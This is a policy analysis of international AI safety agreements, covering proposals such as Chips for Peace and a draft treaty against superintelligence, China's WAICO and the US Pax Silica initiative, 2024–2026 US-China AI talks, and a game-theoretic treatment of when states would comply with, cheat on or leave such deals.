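In 2024 Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", named after Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s. A US-led coalition would regulate its own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI with other states, and stop non-members from undercutting either commitment. The shared benefits would partly compensate members for the cost of regulation. The plan therefore combines a reward with a penalty, roughly as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does.

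Belfield borrows more directly from the nuclear system. He proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor safeguards and promote access to AI. Only states whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Likewise, within each country, a company that refused oversight could not buy enough chips to train a frontier model. The first step would be a registry that gives every advanced chip its own number, followed by random audits and later perhaps security features built into the chips.

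Chips are a better benefit to revoke than vaccines because withholding chips from a state that breaks the rules also makes it less able to do what the rules forbid. For the same reason, chips are an awkward reward. The more of them the members hand out, the more computers someone has to inspect.

The threat also works only on states that have to import chips, so it weakens as a country learns to make good chips itself. Belfield assumes that progress in AI will keep depending on huge amounts of computing power. He accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if better methods let developers train strong models with far less.

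### A pause that may never come

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would let developers train models above a set size only under strict oversight, with audits of the model, its security and the company's management. A network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable.

This makes the treaty easier to sign than one that guarantees a halt. Suppose a state would lose 10 units from a pause and sees a 20 percent chance that the institutes will order one. Its expected loss is 2 units. A government that thinks AI is safe will expect no pause, while one that thinks AI is dangerous will expect the pause it wants, so both can sign the same text without settling their disagreement.

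The disagreement would return when the institutes had to decide. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's statement that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A government facing an order to pause would therefore find plenty to dispute, and its companies would press it to do so.

Governments would also have to choose which models need oversight. Researchers usually measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the lowest threshold ranges from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Negotiators could easily adjust such a number. Developers would lose less under a higher threshold, and governments that worry more could ask for something else in return.

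Some of the proposals also set a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could develop models. Members would then share in the frontier work, and a state that wants independence may value that more than cheap access to someone else's model.

### The draft agreement against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go much further. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until it can be done safely, which they think might take decades. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as much computation as the draft would allow.

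The proposal would also restrict research, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability. It cites an estimate that the requirement falls to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would have taken 243 times as much computing power at the start. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. A university in a country with no AI industry could easily own that many.

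The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council that could later admit other states. The draft offers members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and they could keep using existing AI. Under Article I, members would deny non-members AI chips and chip factories that might let them develop superintelligence without supervision. Members would enforce this with export controls, and could add visa bans and economic sanctions. If a state still tried to build superintelligence, members could act to disrupt the project.

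The main text covers the benefits of joining in one sentence and the penalties in much more detail. For a state without frontier developers, the offer looks more like the American and European threat to leave the old GATT than like an exchange. Such a state might gain a little from supervised computing, but it would sign mainly because staying out would be worse. The penalties could bring in nearly every country if Washington and Beijing both enforced them. They would probably also cause the kind of resentment that followed the Uruguay Round, especially among states without a seat on the council.

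Scher and colleagues suggest reaching the full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. This would give the larger powers time to work out better terms for everyone else.

### Offers without safety conditions

While researchers were drafting these proposals, China and the United States began making offers to other states on much easier terms. China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Indonesia among them. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026) reports that the organisation had 38 founding members by November and that China was the first to ratify.

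The founding agreement includes safety among its aims, but the ministry's summary mentions no limits that members must place on their own AI. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists the organization's main tasks as aligning technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. President Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The offer is a generous gesture, but the benefit to each country would be small. Even if the other 37 founding members took every place, each would get about 27 a year.

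Shortly before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plan with 14 other international AI bodies and agreements. Only China's own 2023 declaration also combined membership open to any state, no test of political values and a focus on development. They also found that nobody had specified who would pay for the organisation or how it would make decisions. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance after the signing.

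The American offer is Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of minerals, energy, chips and other inputs to AI. Seven countries, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, signed its declaration in December 2025. By August 2026, 25 had signed, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). In June 2026 the United States promised $50 million in foreign assistance, a platform to ease trade in AI supply-chain products and a training programme with Stanford University, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026).

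In November, India, the United States and eight other countries signed a further declaration on protecting these supply chains (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026).

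Nearly three dozen countries have signed a separate Pax Silica declaration that commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Such declarations are usually political promises rather than binding law, but a government that signed one and then joined a strict safety treaty would have to justify the decision to the United States.

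The Carnegie Endowment notes that some observers have called Pax Silica a club whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Japan and South Korea belong to it, and the Netherlands, home to the leading maker of chip-printing machines, joined in June. A treaty like Belfield's would need the same countries to control chip sales, and they are already organising, though to protect their supplies from rivals rather than to make AI safer.

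### What the easier offers do to the price

Suppose joining a safety treaty would make a state worse off by 2, but the treaty's members offer it benefits worth 5. The state gains 3 overall, so it signs. Now suppose another power offers benefits worth 4 with no safety conditions. If the state can accept only one offer, it will reject the treaty unless the members raise theirs above 6. The rival offer has improved what the state gets without the treaty, as the American health agreements have done for some countries in the pathogen talks.

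If the state can accept both offers, the answer depends on how much they overlap. If they don't overlap, the treaty still adds 5 and the state gives up 2. But if the rival's offer meets most of the same needs, so that the two together are worth only 5, the treaty adds 1 and the state still gives up 2. Training places in Shanghai probably wouldn't replace a large supply of computing power, but cheap access to one good model could largely replace cheap access to another.

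The training places and the $50 million are too small to have much increased what states would demand for joining a safety package. Free Chinese models may matter more, because they give a state much of the access a treaty could promise, and nobody can take them back. The research institute CEIAS thinks WAICO may help China spread its AI abroad. It also cites studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones. If those studies are right, these models could make a safety treaty more necessary but also make it harder to persuade states to join.

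Governments can also trade access to chips for things other than safety. The United States relaxed its chip controls for the United Arab Emirates after receiving support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. A state that has already obtained chips this way has less reason to accept inspections in exchange for them.

Delivering some benefits for a few years before agreeing a package might make its promises more believable. Wiaterek and Snoeij argue that past benefit-sharing, in health and in space, has mostly failed to reduce inequalities of power, so poorer countries have reason to doubt new promises. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting now with low-risk help, such as basic digital infrastructure, and leaving more ambitious exchanges for further talks. Givers would then still have the more valuable benefits, such as advanced computing,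 to bargain with later.

Early benefits can also create dependence. A country that has built its public services on American chips or Chinese software would find it hard to refuse safety conditions that the supplier added later. But it could threaten to switch suppliers if the other power asked for less, so neither Washington nor Beijing can demand much in safety commitments while the other offers similar help without them. This is another reason to put both at the head of the coalition, as Scher and colleagues propose.

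## Whether an AI package could be agreed and would last

A coalition led by the United States and China would first need the two governments to agree on something substantial. They have discussed AI officially since May 2024 but have announced nothing that limits what either country may build.

### From Geneva to Busan

The first official dialogue on AI between the United States and China took place in Geneva during Joe Biden's presidency. Singer recounts in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who hoped to end American export controls on advanced chips. China wanted to link the two subjects, the United States refused, and the talks achieved little.

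Biden and President Xi Jinping did agree in Lima that November that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither announced a concession in return, and probably none was needed, since neither seems to have wanted to give that decision to a machine.

In 2025 chips became part of trade bargaining between the United States and China, and AI safety dropped out. After Trump raised tariffs that spring, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. Washington restricted sales to China of chip-design software and of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. By July it had lifted the software restrictions and agreed to license H20 sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 was part of the deal on magnets. Both sides imposed further restrictions in the autumn, then suspended the newest ones for a year when Trump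 and Xi met in Busan, South Korea. None of these deals included a commitment on AI safety.

### Three summits in 2026

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Neither said that the talks depended on trade or chips. Four months later, they had signed nothing on AI, and the chips that Washington had licensed for China still weren't being shipped (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026).

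The United States and China handled AI safety and trade more closely together in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed both in New York on the 20th. China's commerce ministry then said that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that week, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They announced this together with tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods, a two-month extension of their trade truce and further work on rare earths, as ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports.

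The two sets of talks ran roughly in parallel, with the same officials handling both subjects and free to connect them later. They were not yet linked, because neither side said it would withhold the incident channel if the tariff talks failed. China's foreign ministry also described the AI dialogue as "integral to" its vision of a stable relationship with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A government that sees the dialogue this way may well suspend it when relations deteriorate, even if nobody has made that a condition.

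It is unclear whether the next round took place on time. The White House promised it "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026", according to the official texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Asked for a date on 8 October, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning referred the question to the department in charge. On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been conversations "at a technical level" but he had nothing to announce, according to Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). Those conversations may have been the promised round or only preparation for it. Bessent said the same day that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*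 (2026).

Three days before that summit, the Commerce Department restricted exports to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them. The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation meant to control AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

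The most specific result concerned weapons. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, and that this had "nothing to do with competition". In this case, at least, the American side explicitly kept safety separate from chips and trade. A week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

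Xi accepted this understanding in the same week that Washington tightened its chip controls. That is some evidence that the two governments can agree on safety without a trade, but they give up very little by making this promise. It doesn't show whether China would accept a limit on the size of its models without getting something in return.

### The dispute over chips for safety

A "chips for safety" deal would ease American export controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. Singer thinks Washington should reject it now, as it did in 2024, and that a grand bargain to end the competition over AI is neither realistic nor desirable. He wants narrow talks on extreme risks, starting with how to test models for them. He thinks such talks have become possible because China now takes these risks more seriously. The Shanghai AI Lab, for instance, has developed its own tests for extreme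 risks, and an Anthropic co-founder said its results resembled his company's.

Even in these talks, Singer would bar each side from explaining how it tries to make models reveal sensitive data, and from sharing specialised biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Chow reports that some former American officials see another advantage in the talks, which could show Washington what Beijing is building and where it is vulnerable. Both governments would then gain from the talks themselves, so neither would have to offer the other concessions to attend.

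The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, also argues for keeping AI safety separate from other negotiations. She writes that existential risks "can't become bargaining chips", and that neither side should trade tariff truces or chip access for promises about dangers that cross borders. She doesn't expect the two countries to trust each other, but she hopes each will learn enough about the other's fears and actions to stop using the other's supposed recklessness as an excuse for its own.

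The pathogen talks suggest another reason for caution. Other countries learned from Indonesia's refusal to share its viruses that withholding samples could bring rewards. If Washington gave China chips in exchange for each safety measure, Chinese officials would have some reason to hold back measures they already wanted, and American officials could hold back measures that they wanted too.

The case for linking starts with China being behind. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In July Xi said that AI must always stay under human control but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Washington has justified both blacklists and export controls on national security grounds, so this suspicion is not far-fetched. A common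 limit on training would leave the United States with more chips and more experience. If Washington asks for such a limit while cutting off Chinese access to computing power, officials in Beijing can reasonably suspect that the limit has the same purpose as the export controls. Easing the controls would be one way to show otherwise.

The exchange could also work in principle. Suppose a limit on Chinese training is worth +6 to the United States and −2 to China, while access to American chips is worth −3 to the United States and +5 to China. The package then gives each country +3. In 2025 Washington traded chips for metals, so it can hardly object that they are too sensitive to trade.

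But these two issues affect each other. More chips would make it easier for China to break the limit, so granting access might lower the United States' payoff by 8 instead of 3, and it would then refuse the package. China may also want the chips less than Washington assumes. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, writes that Beijing would rather accept weaker local chips for a time than depend permanently on a supplier that can cut it off. Bessent gave this view some support by saying that China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip it may buy under licence. If access is worth only 1 to China, its total payoff from the package is −1.

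MacCarthy concludes instead that the United States should relax its controls anyway, because they only hurry China towards self-sufficiency. If he is right, Washington's leverage is shrinking, and anyone who wants to trade it for safety should do so soon. But the Chinese government and Chinese companies may want different things. The companies were renting restricted chips in foreign data centres until the new rule, so at least some of them still valued access that their government distrusts.

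Singer and Thorbecke have the better argument on incident warnings and testing methods, where both countries gain from the exchange itself. Their argument is weaker on limits that would hurt one country much more than the other, because if nobody may offer compensation, that country will accept only if it is very frightened.

### When a state would keep an AI agreement

If both countries sign an agreement, each will keep it if cheating would gain it no more than it would lose once the other responded. With the multiplier of 4 from the earlier examples, a loss of 1 in every later year counts as a loss of 4 today.

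Say a state would gain 10 by secretly training a forbidden model, and the shared safety it would forfeit is worth 1 a year.

| What the state receives | Gain from cheating | What cheating would cost it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared safety only | 10 | 4 × 1 = 4 | Cheats |
| Safety and revocable access worth 2 a year | 10 | 4 × 3 = 12 | Complies |
| Safety and the same value in chips at the start | 10 | 4 × 1 = 4 | Cheats |
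| Safety and revocable access that makes cheating easier | 13 | 4 × 3 = 12 | Cheats |

The chips in the third row may be worth 8 to the recipient, as much as the access in the second, and they may well persuade it to sign. They do nothing to make it comply, because it keeps them whatever it does. (A supplier could withhold spare parts and newer models, but then only those would count as revocable.)

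The last row describes rented computers that the state can also use for forbidden training. If the state finishes training before anyone notices, it can copy the model and no longer needs the computers. In this example, the deal survives only if access raises the gain from cheating by 2 or less. A supplier could limit the increase by renting computers only for running approved models and by checking how customers use them, but this would also make access less valuable to the state. If that value fell from 2 a year to 1, the deal would fail because the state would lose only 8 by cheating, too little to deter it.

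The recipient also has to believe that access will continue if it complies. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-four chance each year that the supplier will permanently stop for some unrelated reason. Future access is then worth 3 instead of 8, so the recipient would lose only 7 by cheating, and it cheats. The deal holds only if this yearly risk is no more than about 6 percent.

Washington would struggle to offer anything that steady. In 2025 it stopped licensing the H20, then relented within a few months. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. MacCarthy expected this to bring tighter controls from Congress and the administration, though the scandal had no bearing on whether China was keeping any promise about AI. The AI Overwatch Act, part of the Senate's defence bill, would give Congress power over advanced chip exports. A president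 who promised access to chips could then find, as Nixon did over Soviet tariffs, that Congress had attached its own conditions.

The package would also have to give the United States a reason to comply, since it has more computers than China and might gain even more from breaking a limit. The obvious benefit for China to offer is a supply of rare earths, which it could cut off if the United States broke the limit. But Beijing has already restricted that supply in the tariff dispute, so Americans would doubt it as much as China doubts the supply of chips. Each government would be relying on a benefit that the other has recently cut off for reasons unrelated to AI.

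### Whether anyone would notice a breach

A state loses nothing by cheating if nobody finds out. In the successful example, the expected loss is 12 multiplied by the chance of discovery, so that chance has to be at least five in six for the deal to hold. The deal would also fail if the others took two years to notice, because the state would then gain 18 by cheating and lose only 9.6.

Inspectors could probably find a very large training run, because it needs thousands of advanced chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. They would have much more trouble finding a smaller run spread over several sites, or research into cheaper training methods. Renting computers to a state would let the supplier monitor those machines, but not the ones the state owns.

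Export controls could both help and hinder an inspectorate. Another measure in the defence bill, the Chip Security Act, would require businesses to track their chips to stop smuggling, and the inspectorate could use the same records to find out where computing power is concentrated. But if the controls push China to build its own chips, more of its computing power will come from hardware that American companies neither sold nor track.

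The promises the two governments have actually made are even harder to check. After a missile strike, an outsider can't tell whether an officer considered the decision or approved a machine's recommendation in two seconds. The incident channel is also hard to check. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the governments haven't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. Without an agreed definition of a serious incident, a government that stays silent can always say the event wasn't serious enough to report.

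Undetectable cheating matters less when there is little to gain from it. A government that hides an AI accident avoids some embarrassment and perhaps keeps a technical secret, but it may lose the other side's help if the accident spreads. The incident channel can be useful even if each side expects the other to leave some things out of its reports. A limit on training can't work that way, because one large hidden breach could defeat its purpose.

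### When the lead changes

The cheating condition assumes that the gains and losses stay the same from year to year, but in AI they probably won't. A lead of a few months that seems comfortable when negotiations begin may disappear before legislatures vote.

A country that is far behind might gain only 6 from breaking a limit, since one secret model would not bring it level. When it is nearly level, the same breach could put it ahead and be worth 14. A package that held when a breach would gain the country 10 and lose it 12 would then fail, although neither side had broken a promise or changed its mind about the danger. The leading country might become more interested in a limit as its lead shrinks, because the limit would preserve what was left, so the two countries could easily want the same agreement at different times.

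The leverage also shrinks if Chinese factories make access to foreign computing less valuable. If that access is worth 2 a year now but falls to 0.5, the loss from cheating falls from 12 to 6. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, which would give the United States time, but he was defending the controls and so had an interest in saying this.

A government might think that whoever gets ahead first will make the agreement irrelevant. If it adds a chance of about 6 percent a year that this happens, the multiplier falls from 4 to 3, which is enough to make the package fail, at 10 against 9. People in AI companies and governments disagree about this chance by far more than 6 percentage points.

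If a serious accident persuaded both governments that shared safety was worth 2.5 a year instead of 1, a government that cheated would lose 10 even without any chips in the deal, just enough for the agreement to hold. China's growing interest in frontier risks is a move in this direction. Thorbecke cites the research group Concordia AI, which found that Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on the subject rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers published any safety test results alongside a release over the past year, so companies do not yet routinely act on the researchers' concern.

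Negotiators can't predict which of these changes will come first, but they can make the terms adjustable. They could review the limit and the amount of access every year, say, and increase the access if the gain from cheating seems to have grown. But each review gives both sides another chance to threaten to walk away, so very frequent reviews could make the deal less stable. The September extension of the tariff truce, for example, runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, so the leaders will have to deal with the truce again at their next meeting, in Miami in December.

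### How a state could leave

A state that no longer wants an agreement can cheat or leave openly, and the exit terms affect which it chooses. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended the notice one day before it took effect, and claimed in 2003 that it had to wait only one more day. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice, which the United States gave before withdrawing.

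The notice period for leaving an AI agreement should be at least as long as the other members need to react. If a departing state can train a dangerous model in six months and the others need a year to restart their own programmes, three months of warning won't help them much. Inspections should continue during the notice period, and revocable benefits should stop when it begins. Otherwise a state could spend its last months using those benefits to prepare for its departure.

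If the penalties for leaving are very heavy, a member that thinks it has a fair chance of hiding a breach would do better to stay in and cheat. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a former member would face the same penalties as any other outsider. Suppose a state that leaves openly gains only 5, because the others have time to prepare, and loses 12 in benefits and 10 through sanctions. If it cheats secretly, it gains 10 and loses 22 only if it is caught. With a one-in-three chance of discovery, the state would on average come out about 3 ahead by cheating, compared with 17 behind by leaving. Lighter penalties for leaving openly would not keep a determined state in, but they might lead it to leave openly instead of cheating, which would give the others warning.

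A fixed end date causes a different problem. In the last year, a state has no future benefits to lose, so it cheats. With five years left, the lost benefits in the example are worth only about 8 instead of 12, so a state already gains more by cheating than by complying. If nobody expected a renewal, a ten-year agreement would be at risk of cheating from its second year. An agreement that continues unless the parties end it avoids this problem.

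Governments will still ask when a limit on AI ends. A safety limit should end when it has achieved its objective, and the parties would have to define that objective in testable terms. "Until AI is safe" does not meet that standard, because tests cannot yet certify that AI is safe. If both governments had to agree that the objective had been met, each would also have a veto and could demand something else before allowing the other's companies to resume. A technical panel could advise, but Washington and Beijing are unlikely to let anyone else make the decision.

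The agreement should also specify what happens to one half if the other ends. Otherwise one withdrawal may end both, as happened with the ABM Treaty and START II. If China lost its access to computing because of a quarrel over Taiwan, a strict link would release it at once from the limit on training. It would be safer to keep the limit in force and let China demand an equivalent benefit, such as computing in a third country, within a fixed time.

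### Which packages could last

The narrow understandings that the two governments have begun to reach have the best prospects. Suppose a state would gain 3 by hiding an incident, but would stop receiving warnings worth 1 a year, or 4 in total. The incident channel would then hold without any concessions on chips or tariffs. Suppose instead that the channel is tied to a trade truce worth 2 a year to the state, or 8 in total, and that the state could gain 10 by breaking the truce. If breaking either agreement ends both, the state would gain 13 and lose 12 by breaking both, so the channel would fail along with the truce. This is the strongest reason for keeping the AI dialogue out of the trade talks that have hosted it so far. The drawback of the narrow understandings is that warnings and shared testing methods don't limit what anyone can build.

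The most plausible true package is a limit on training backed by access to computing that the supplier can revoke. The supplier would have to rent out the computing rather than ship chips, watch for forbidden training and keep politics from interrupting the service. Inspectors would also need a very good chance of finding a large secret training run. Such a deal between the United States and China looks out of reach for now, because the November rule restricts the kind of rented access it would use and Beijing doesn't want to depend on such access.

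The same package better suits countries with no frontier developer. They have little to gain from breaking a limit, so modest access could be enough to keep them in the agreement, provided no rival supplier offers the same access without conditions. Their restraint matters less today, but would matter more if training became cheap enough for them to develop frontier models themselves.

Trading chips for promises fails the first test, and delivering the chips in stages only postpones the failure until the last shipment. A complete halt to frontier development is the hardest agreement to support with benefits, because breaking it would probably bring an enormous gain that no realistic amount of rented computing would match. A halt could last only if both governments feared the technology enough to want the halt for its own sake, and each could see that the other was keeping to it.
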